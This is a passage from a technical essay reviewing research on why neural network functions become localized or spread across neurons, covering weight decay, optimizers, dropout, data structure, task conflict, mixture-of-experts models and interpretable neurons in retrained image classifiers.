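Han, Bordt and colleagues (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026) varied weight decay while pretraining models of up to 4 billion parameters. With more decay, a simple linear classifier could usually read sentiment and topic from the activations more accurately. Decay also reduced the number of directions used by the matrix that determines which tokens an attention head attends to. In a 1-billion-parameter model, a decay of 1.0 roughly halved this number, while 0.1 left it close to the maximum. Han and colleagues explain this with an argument from Kobayashi and colleagues. The matrix is a product of two others, and penalizing the squared weights of both amounts to penalizing the sum of the product's singular values, which are its strengths along separate directions.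 This pushes weak directions to zero.

These experiments measured accuracy, loss and directions. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares the losses of models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. There appears to be no test from 2025 or 2026 that varies weight decay in a language model and counts how many neurons or heads each function then needs.

### Fewer directions, but not fewer neurons

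Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights (an L2 penalty), which rotation doesn't change. The penalty is 1 for a feature with weights (1, 0) on two neurons, and about 1 for weights (0.71, 0.71). In the basic toy model, rotating all the directions together also leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent has the same symmetry, because rotating the starting weights rotates the weights at every later step in the same way. If the starting weights are random and equally likely to point in any direction, training is therefore no more likely to align features with single neurons than with any other directions. A random direction in a layer of 100 neurons has an effective number of neurons of about 34.

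Something else has to break the symmetry, such as an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. For weight vectors of length 1, the penalty is 1 for (1, 0), about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71), and 10 for a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons. Some methods for forcing localization use penalties of this kind.

A ReLU also breaks the symmetry, since it makes the neurons a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

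Even with ReLUs, the weight decay penalty can be the same whether one neuron or several perform a computation. Suppose one neuron has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, so the squares add up to 2. Four identical neurons with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.5 would produce the same output, since each would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their eight squared weights also add up to 2. If decay applied only to the outgoing weights, using four neurons would lower the penalty, because they could keep incoming weights of 1 and use outgoing weights of 0.25, whose squares add up to 0.25 instead of 1.

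### Adam gives coordinates a special role

Plain gradient descent, or SGD, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. This makes the training path depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, a gradient of (1, 0) moves one weight, but the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees moves both by a full step.

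*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for this effect in a model with 200 million parameters. The architecture gave no reason to expect any of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates to be special, yet in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them sometimes took extremely large values. If features pointed in random directions, the stream's values would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation of the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

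They then tested other explanations for the large values. LayerNorm, which rescales the stream, treats coordinates slightly differently, but the large values remained after they replaced it with a version that treats all coordinates the same. Rounding errors didn't seem to be responsible either, since rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss.

The most informative experiment placed fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers throughout training. The models learned as well as they did without the rotations, and the stream no longer had special coordinates. When all the layers shared one rotation, the large values appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computing. When each layer had its own rotation, only small traces of them remained. The researchers provisionally attributed the special coordinates to the Adam optimizer. A later post, *adam optimizer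 causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories and found that the special coordinates disappeared when SGD replaced Adam.

Adam can concentrate large values in a few coordinates even when the model doesn't need this to perform well, so a large value in one coordinate is not evidence that a function depends on that coordinate alone. Adam itself may still benefit from the usual coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained worse under some random rotations of the weights, especially those that mixed weights from the whole network.

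Newer optimizers may change this. Muon adjusts its steps along the singular directions of a whole weight matrix, so if the gradient rotates, the update rotates with it. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the developers of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 used a version of Muon, though models trained this way typically still use Adam for their embeddings. Muon would probably give coordinates less of a special role, leaving the activation function as the main reason features line up with neurons.

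Adam also affects how well a model learns rare tokens. When a rare token finally appears, its gradient is large, and Adam immediately divides by a measure that includes this large gradient. During the long gap that follows, the measure shrinks, so the many small updates that lower the token's probability become relatively stronger. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed this for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. If a token appears at regular intervals, the ratio of its predicted probability to its true frequency tends to

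κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory. At κ = 1, the prediction is 77% of the true frequency, and at κ = 10 it is 3%. SGD has no such bias. In simulations, Adam behaved similarly, and for very rare tokens that appeared at random times the bias was even larger than the formula predicts.

This matters less with larger batches. With 4,096 tokens per batch and a common Adam setting, κ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about one in 80,000. With four million tokens per batch, the threshold falls to about one in 80 million, which would exempt most of a normal vocabulary.

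### Sharing neurons by accident

Features can also end up on the same neuron when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. They trained a toy network with an L1 penalty on its hidden activations, in which every feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Learning strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all of them by the same amount, so the largest weight grows and the others go to zero. Each feature ends up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start, and this can be the same neuron for two features.

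Two features have the same best neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one is driven off. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU at the output hides the interference and both stay. With n features, there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this formula gives 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. The experiments matched the formula fairly well. A network with 16 times as many neurons as features can therefore still have a few features that are each localized on one neuron but share that neuron with another feature.

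This set-up makes sharing unusually easy because each input contains exactly one feature. In real text, unrelated features occasionally occur together, and it is unclear how often they would have to do so for training to separate them.

### Dropout and noise

Dropout rewards redundancy. Suppose a network stores a value of 1 in k identical neurons and adds up their equal contributions. If each neuron drops out with probability q and the remaining ones are scaled up to compensate, the average squared error is

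q / ((1 − q)k)

With q = 0.5, one neuron gives an error of 1 and ten neurons give 0.1. As the earlier example showed, weight decay need not penalize ten copies more than one. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes a more general, information-theoretic argument by Marshall and Kirchner that spreading features redundantly over neurons protects a network against noise and dropout. This fits the apparent duplicates in the networks that Gale and colleagues trained with dropout. An experimenter who switches off one neuron at a time can easily miss such duplicates.

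Training can also add random noise to every neuron's activation. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in each neuron, rotation doesn't change its distribution, so in a linear layer it doesn't favour using one neuron over many. With ReLUs, a neuron whose input is well below zero passes on no noise, which favours having few neurons active at once. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise, like the L1 penalty, can lead unrelated features to share a neuron by accident.

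## When does the structure of the data separate functions?

Whether a network gives two features separate neurons or mixes them can depend on which values of the features occur together in the training data. Weight decay and noise don't explain the difference, because they act on all features in the same way.

*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proves when it is best for a simple network with more neurons than variables to give each variable its own neuron. Such a network always has enough neurons to do this, but under some conditions mixing variables within neurons is more efficient.

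### The cost of keeping activity positive

The network has to encode several variables so that weighted sums of its neurons' activity, plus constants, recover every variable exactly. Activity can't be negative. Many encodings satisfy this, and the theorem describes the one that minimizes

average of Σ zᵢ² + λ(sum of squared weights)

where zᵢ is the activity of neuron i. Dorrell and colleagues treat the first term as an energy cost, since neurons in the brain use energy to fire. Artificial networks often have ReLUs and weight decay, but standard language-model training has no penalty on activity.

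The condition is easiest to derive for two variables, s₁ and s₂, that are uncorrelated and average zero. One neuron can encode a mixture of them,

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

or two neurons can encode one each:

z′ = w₁s₁ + b′

z″ = w₂s₂ + b″

Each bias has to be just large enough to keep its neuron from going negative, since a larger one would waste energy:

b = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

b′ = −min(w₁s₁)

b″ = −min(w₂s₂)

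The average of z² is then w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b², where ⟨ ⟩ stands for an average. For the two separate neurons, the first two terms are the same, but b′² + b″² replaces b². So mixing costs less when

b² < b′² + b″²

Suppose both weights are 1 and each variable has a minimum of −1. The separate neurons need biases of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If both variables can be at their minimum on the same input, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, for a penalty of 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. If the sum of the variables never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's penalty is 1.44, which is lower than that of the separate neurons. The two penalties are equal when the lowest sum is about −1.41.

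When the wave cos t is at −1, cos 2t is at +1, and their sum never falls below −1.125. The squared bias of a neuron that mixes them is therefore about 1.27, less than the total of 2 for two separate neurons. But cos t and cos(√2·t) eventually come arbitrarily close to −1 at the same time, so a neuron that mixes them needs a squared bias of almost 4. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step, to produce pairs of waves. The networks mixed two waves if one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other, and used separate neurons if the ratio was irrational. Ratios such as 3:2 also led to separate neurons.

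The full theorem covers any number of variables and allows correlations. After shifting each variable to average zero, and flipping its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum, the best encoding gives each neuron at most one variable if and only if

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every possible mixture of two or more variables. If a single mixture violates the inequality, at least some neurons should be mixed. The strength of the weight penalty, λ, doesn't appear, because separate neurons already minimize that penalty for any given strength of encoding.

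A simpler sufficient condition for separation is that the data include all four combinations of two variables' minimum and maximum values. Separate neurons are then best, even if the variables are strongly correlated and some of those combinations are rare.

The theorem limits how many variables a neuron encodes, so it predicts when variables are entangled. It does not predict how localized each variable is, because splitting the neuron that encodes it into several weaker copies need not increase the penalty, as with weight decay.

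For sparse features, separating them can save very little energy, measured as average squared activity. Suppose two on/off features are each on with probability p, and both on with probability q. A neuron that adds them has the value 1 when one is on and 2 when both are, so its energy is 2p + 2q. Two separate neurons have a total energy of 2p. Separating the features therefore saves only about 1% of the energy if they are independent and each is on in 1% of inputs, and none if they never occur together.

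### Removing corners from the data

Dorrell and colleagues tested whether these ideas apply to nonlinear networks by training a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons on images of 81 pixels, divided into nine regions of nine pixels. Each image had one pixel switched on, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. With penalties on weights and activity, and all combinations of region and position equally common, the hidden neurons split into one group for "what" and another for "where". Without the ReLUs and the penalties, each neuron responded to both.

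They then changed which combinations appeared in training. Removing one combination from a corner of the 9 × 9 grid didn't mix the neurons, but removing more of the corner did, and the mixing grew as they removed more. Removing combinations along the diagonals had little effect, even when this took one from each corner. Repeating the combinations on a diagonal, which correlates "what" and "where" but keeps all the corners, caused less mixing than cutting a corner, even when both changes made the two variables equally informative about each other. A network trained to compress and reconstruct realistic images showed the same pattern.

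The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, which real training doesn't require. In another experiment, the data consisted of only the four corners of a square, one of which occurred 1% of the time. The network encoded the two variables separately, as the theorem predicts, when the penalty for errors was large. With a smaller penalty, it mixed the variables and made errors on the rare corner. A few exceptions in the training data may therefore not be enough to separate two functions that otherwise always occur together.

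A minority of the data is sometimes enough to separate two functions. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track their position in a room and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, while in others it was always in one of two places. The networks encoded position and reward in separate neurons unless the reward was limited to two places in every room. This could explain why one study of rodent brains found that rewards distort the activity of cells that track position, while another found that these cells continue to encode only position.

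The same theory gives a reason to be careful when classifying neurons. In a network that tracked three objects with correlated positions, each neuron encoded one object. But an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the neurons for the third seemed to respond to the other two.

Gale and colleagues found that whether neurons become selective also depends on how reliably a feature marks a category. Their inputs were strings of 500 bits in ten categories, and each category had its own block of 50 bits that were always on. When they randomly switched off some of the bits in these blocks, fewer neurons became selective for a single category. None did when about 40% of the block was off, even though bits in the block were still on nearly twice as often as bits outside it. More neurons became selective when there were fewer examples per category, or when the bits outside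 the block were mostly off. A dedicated neuron seems to be most useful when a category has a reliable marker that stands out from the rest of the input.

### Tasks that disagree

Two tasks can also need the same feature for different purposes. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) studied this in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* with three inputs, U, V and W, each randomly 1 or −1. In task A, the network receives U and V and should ignore U and output bV. In task B, it receives U and W and should output aU + cW.

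The network multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results, so it has to use the same coefficient for U in both tasks. The correct coefficient is 0 for task A and a for task B. If the tasks are equally common, the best compromise is a/2, which gives an average squared error of a²/4 on each task.

Three attention heads contribute to each coefficient. The loss depends only on the sum of their contributions, so the heads could share U's coefficient equally or one head could supply all of it. Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent from sufficiently small random weights puts almost all of it in one head. While the weights are small, a head's contribution is roughly the product of four trained numbers, and it grows faster when those numbers are larger. By the time the fastest-growing contribution has corrected the error, the others have barely changed. Similarly, in the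 toy network of Lecomte and colleagues, each feature ended up on the neuron where it had the largest starting weight.

V and W become concentrated too, so conflict doesn't cause the concentration. Each feature's head is random and independent of the others. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, U's head contains neither V nor W, so removing it removes only U. If a = 2, task A's error then falls from 1 to 0 and task B's rises from 1 to 4. Task A also improves if U and W share a head without V, since task A never uses W. Removing U's head therefore helps task A with probability at least 2/3. Training has reached the best compromise between the tasks, so a removal that improves task A makes task B worse.

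Nguyen and colleagues also looked for heads in language models whose removal improves performance. For each model and test, they switched off every head in turn on one set of examples and kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best results. They then tried all combinations of up to three of these and measured the best combination on new examples. The models had about 3 billion parameters and 576 or 672 heads. All 12 combinations of model and test improved (accuracy in percent, before and after removal):

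| Test | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

In SmolLM3, removing at most three heads eliminated 44% of the arithmetic errors. Most of the other gains were much smaller, such as 1.6 points on MBPP, which is eight more correct programs out of 500. It is unclear how much the choice of heads depends on the examples used in the search.

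Nguyen and colleagues say that their theorem offers a possible mechanism for these gains but doesn't identify their cause. If conflict between tasks were the cause, removing the heads should harm some other task that they help with, but the accuracies in the table don't test this. The nearest evidence comes from multilingual models. As Nguyen and colleagues note, Held and Yang found in 2023 that removing heads associated with interference between languages could improve performance in a chosen language.

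### When tasks share parts

Tasks that need the same computation can train the same weights, which then learn faster. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses this in networks with M kinds of input and M kinds of output. Each task maps one kind of input to one kind of output, so there are M² possible tasks, all with the same underlying mapping. The network can use a separate path for each task or send several tasks through a common hidden layer. The researchers hand-set the gates that open and close these paths, and the rest of the network is linear.

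Suppose that P tasks use the same hidden layer and training covers all M² tasks. For weights of a given size, the hidden layer learns at a speed proportional to P/M², and the weights leading into and out of it learn at a speed proportional to √P/M². With M = 10, a hidden layer used by all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as one used by a single task, and the weights on either side learn 10 times as fast. The shared path therefore removes most of the error before the separate paths have learned much, and little error is left to train them.

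The advantage is smaller when training covers fewer pairs of inputs and outputs. The networks reliably learned shared solutions once training covered about 40% of the pairs, and they could then solve the remaining pairs too. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with transformed versions of two standard image datasets. The starting weights also had to be small. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained pairs just as well, but they kept a different random code for each kind of input and failed on the untrained pairs. Small starting weights therefore promote concentration in both theories, though Nguyen and colleagues' theory sends each feature to a random head, while Saxe and colleagues' theory sends the computation to the path that serves the most tasks.

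Earlier experiments had found much less sharing in ordinary networks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and learned a mask to delete as many weights as possible while preserving one task. They trained one set of networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The masks for the two sums barely overlapped, although a network could have used the same weights for both. In a simple feedforward network, deleting the weights needed for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the second was still 94%. In a recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%.

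Other networks had to add or multiply, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. They suggest that ordinary networks have trouble learning to route different inputs to the same computation. The gates in Saxe and colleagues' analysis provide this routing in advance. Sharing also has little benefit in the double-addition task, since one adder would serve only two tasks and each input pair has only one output.

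Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in the arrangement of the pixels. The network mostly used new weights for each task until it ran out of them, even though a new first layer could have undone each rearrangement and left the later layers unchanged.

Recurrent networks that learn many related tasks share more between tasks. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 20 tasks and found that switching off a group of neurons impaired the tasks that shared a particular computation. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated why, using networks trained on 15 tasks. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it, and responds in the same direction, while in another it responds in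 the opposite direction.

Both tasks used the same memory. During the delay, the network's activity settled at a point on a ring, and the position of that point recorded a direction. Many other tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring, while tasks that required remembering a category shared a different memory with two stable states. Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable patterns of activity *dynamical motifs*. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, although the researchers had expected sharing to result from a shortage of neurons.

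Switching off a group of neurons involved in delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Switching off a group involved in responding in the opposite direction hardly changed how the network processed tasks that required responding in the same direction. So the subtasks were localized in groups of neurons, while the tasks that used them were entangled, like the overlapping parity tasks that Michaud and colleagues studied. Some computations were specific to a single task.

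The motifs corresponded to groups of neurons only if activity couldn't be negative. Networks whose neurons could also take negative values learned similar motifs, but spread them over combinations of neurons. Driscoll and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one Dorrell and colleagues would give. On their account, a network places motifs that would interfere with each other in directions at right angles. When activity can't be negative and its size is penalized, the penalty is lowest if those directions line up with single neurons.

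Few of the more recent papers on these shared parts retest them. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) uses the 15 tasks as a standard test for methods that infer how a network computes, and treats the shared motifs as established. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) looks for the same kind of reuse in the brains of two monkeys that had learned to switch between three related tasks.

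### Faces, objects and changing goals

Some tasks benefit from different features, so a network can share less between them. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained two image networks with the same design, one to recognize faces and the other to recognize objects. *A tale of two lexica* reports that each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. Features that help tell faces apart are evidently less useful for telling objects apart, so a network that has to do both can benefit from developing separate parts.

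Even categories within one task can have weights of their own. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights that an image classifier needed only for airplanes, its accuracy fell sharply on airplanes but hardly changed on the other classes. It mistook many airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. The classifier apparently still had the features that airplanes share with these classes.

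An older idea is that networks become modular when their goals keep changing. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of networks whose overall goal switched repeatedly while its subproblems stayed the same. For example, a network might first have to detect two shapes together and later either one. If each shape has its own module, only the part that combines the modules' outputs needs to change. Kashtan and Alon suggested that changing goals push the population towards networks that need only small changes to solve any of the goals well, and that these networks are modular.

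Simulated evolution toward a fixed goal usually produces networks without clear modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) explains that such networks are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because there are so many ways to connect them that one nearly always improves performance.

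According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), changing goals produce modularity only when they change at certain rates, and in some kinds of network they don't produce it at all. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that changing goals aren't necessary for modularity. Their simulated networks became much more modular when evolution favoured fewer or shorter connections as well as good performance. As in the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues, the structure of the task determines which parts can be separated, and a penalty favours separating them.

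In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied small networks that they had divided into modules in advance. The modules specialized only if the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and they did so more readily when resources were very limited. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, a shortage of dimensions makes features overlap. The results are compatible because a shortage can lead modules to specialize while features still share neurons inside each one.

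## How does architecture affect localization?

A network's architecture determines which components it has and which can exchange information. One way to localize functions is to build the network from separate modules and hope that each learns a different function. A network is *structurally* modular if its neurons form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups, and *functionally* modular if the groups do different things.

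### Two modules and one bit

Béna and Goodman tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity, using a task that two modules could divide cleanly. Each module had 25 densely connected neurons and received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognize its own digit and send the other module only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

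They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the connections inside modules with what random wiring would give. For this network,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

so Q is 0 if every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 if the modules are isolated.

One study measured specialization in three ways. The first was to train a separate network to read each digit from one module's activity. The second was to train a readout on both modules and then ablate one module. The third was to hold one digit fixed while varying the other, and measure how much a module's activity changed.

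All three measures gave a similar result. Specialization was still weak when Q was above 0.4, with fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections present, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, Béna and Goodman found that two of their three measures didn't begin to rise until fewer than 1% of the connections remained, or 100 of 10,000 in each direction (*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, 2021). The task needs only one bit to cross between the modules, but the loss doesn't penalize them for sending more.

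The modules specialized less when both received both digits. Their size then became the deciding factor, and they divided the work when a single module was too small to recognize both digits. Passing each module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons increased specialization. Giving each module a separate output and using the more confident one as the answer reduced specialization, because one module often ended up producing every answer, which required it to use both digits.

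Specialization also changed as the network processed an input. With many connections between the modules, specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules began to specialize in that digit. A measurement at a single time step can therefore give the wrong impression of what a module does.

Training can also make modules compete for inputs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes an image classifier that sends each input to only a few groups of neurons. The groups' activity became correlated with particular classes, with almost no loss of accuracy. Forcing the weights to cluster into modules reduced accuracy and didn't give the modules meaningful roles. This suggests that controlling which inputs a module processes separates functions better than controlling its connections.

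### How experts divide the work

Mixture-of-experts language models use this kind of routing on a large scale. They replace the MLP in a layer with N smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a small network called the router gives every expert a score, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where x is the input vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight that depends on its score and is zero for experts that don't run. Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%. Developers adopted this design mainly because it saves computation.

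Routing limits how many components a function can use on any one token, but the function can use different experts on different tokens. How localized it is therefore depends on what the experts specialize in. Some researchers had concluded that experts handle broad subjects such as biology or programming, and others that they respond to particular tokens or to syntax. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* for a view in between, that an expert does a specific job within one kind of text, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

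This view is based on automatic labels for hundreds of experts. The router can select an expert that then adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the labels were drawn from passages where the expert's contribution was substantial. One language model proposed a label from these passages, and another tested it on new text. This method shows what an expert does when it contributes most, but not how many other experts do the same job, so removing a well-labelled expert might not destroy an ability.

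### Are expert neurons less mixed?

Toy models suggest that splitting a network into experts reduces superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adapted the model of Elhage and colleagues by giving each expert its own small hidden space. In one comparison with 20 features, a dense network (one without experts) represented ten features in six dimensions, while three experts with two dimensions each together represented eight. Only one expert ran at a time, so features in different experts could not interfere with each other.

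With total size held constant, networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. The sharp borders between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension also became more gradual. The dense network still had the lowest loss, though networks with many experts came close. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, whether or not they line up with neurons, so their result doesn't show how many neurons each feature uses.

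Herbst and colleagues studied neurons in 12 language models, using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. A concept is readable from a single component if one neuron is enough, and the more neurons the classifier needs, the more spread out the information is.

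In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron in an expert often gave near-perfect results, while dense models usually needed more neurons. The gap was widest with only one neuron (k = 1). Total size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters on each token. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts also did better. Mixtral beat comparable dense models but did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a smaller fraction of its experts.

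The comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer, and in mixture-of-experts models they also chose the best expert, which gave those models more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. A neuron that would respond to both closing brackets and French verbs will therefore seem to detect only brackets if its expert receives only LaTeX.

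inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how much this sorting matters. In two mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on few distinct tokens. But when k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, grouped the same tokens in place of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore comes from the sorting. This may not hold for every model, because in some the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

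The sorting does help with ablation, though. If the router never sends French to the expert, removing the neuron can't directly damage the model's French, however the neuron would have responded to it. The separation between the two functions then depends partly on the router, so changing the router could activate the neuron's response to French.

### Retraining an old image model

Architecture can also affect how easy neurons are to interpret in networks without experts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisited InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that had supplied much of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same and retrained it with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version,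 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Better tools explain some of the improvement. But when Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, which suggests that the architecture had caused part of the problem. Modern image networks such as ConvNeXt gave similar results, with more than 99% of last-layer neurons interpretable, according to 高's (2026) article for the technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

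The percentages depend on how one judges what a neuron detects. A standard method is to adjust the pixels of an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. As 高 explains, the training set contained so many cats and dogs that these images tended to acquire whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata's team constrained the method to keep activations closer to those that real images produce. They also looked at what suppressed each neuron most strongly.

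This led the team to reinterpret the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from fireboats also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. In another famous case, information about cars seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. After tracing gradients and ablating parts of the circuit, the team concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera.

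Such descriptions are more convincing when they predict responses to new images, since a broad enough description can fit almost any two things. The strongest responses may also be a poor guide to what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest range of activations accounted for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs causing weaker activations were often very different from those causing the strongest.

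Whether a neuron is easy to interpret does not show how much the network depends on it. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that neurons that responded mainly to one recognizable category, such as cats, were no more important than neurons that were hard to interpret. A network could have perfectly interpretable neurons and still spread each function over hundreds of them.

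### Coarser concepts in smaller networks

Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will put unrelated features on the same neuron if they rarely occur together. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found interpretable neurons at every size. The smaller networks used coarser concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

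A more extreme test reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information could not bypass this layer. All ten neurons were reportedly still interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle, and two others responded to various circular shapes.

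These results don't necessarily conflict with the toy models of superposition. The features in the basic toy model are independent, so a small network can't replace several of them with one broader concept. Kinds of car, however, look alike, and later layers can use much of the same information about all of them. When Prieto and colleagues trained toy networks on words that occur together, the networks also grouped related words. Real images may have enough such structure that a network rarely needs to combine unrelated features.

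If Cammarata is right about small networks, localization depends on how broadly one defines the function. A small network might use one neuron to recognize cars, while a large one might use dozens, each with a narrower function. Recognizing a particular kind of car could become more localized as the network grows.

A network with interpretable neurons may also have features spread across several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It found interpretable features that previously uninterpretable neurons contributed to, and features that earlier work on single neurons had missed. Cammarata thinks researchers should study the original neurons rather than the autoencoder's features, but presents this as a working hypothesis. According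 to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

### Activation functions that favour single neurons

An activation function can favour single neurons more directly. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual function in language models' MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

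SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

An activation function that multiplies each activation by its softmax share shrinks a feature more when the feature is spread across neurons. Softmax turns a layer's activations into positive shares that add up to 1, with disproportionately large shares for the largest activations. Suppose a layer of four neurons represents a feature with a vector of length 2. If one neuron carries the whole feature, the input (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (1.42, 0, 0, 0). If all four carry it equally, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has a length of only 0.5.

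In a comparison of models of up to 50 billion parameters, the share of neurons for which raters quickly found a clear interpretation rose from 35% without SoLU to 60% with it. The raters read about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from.

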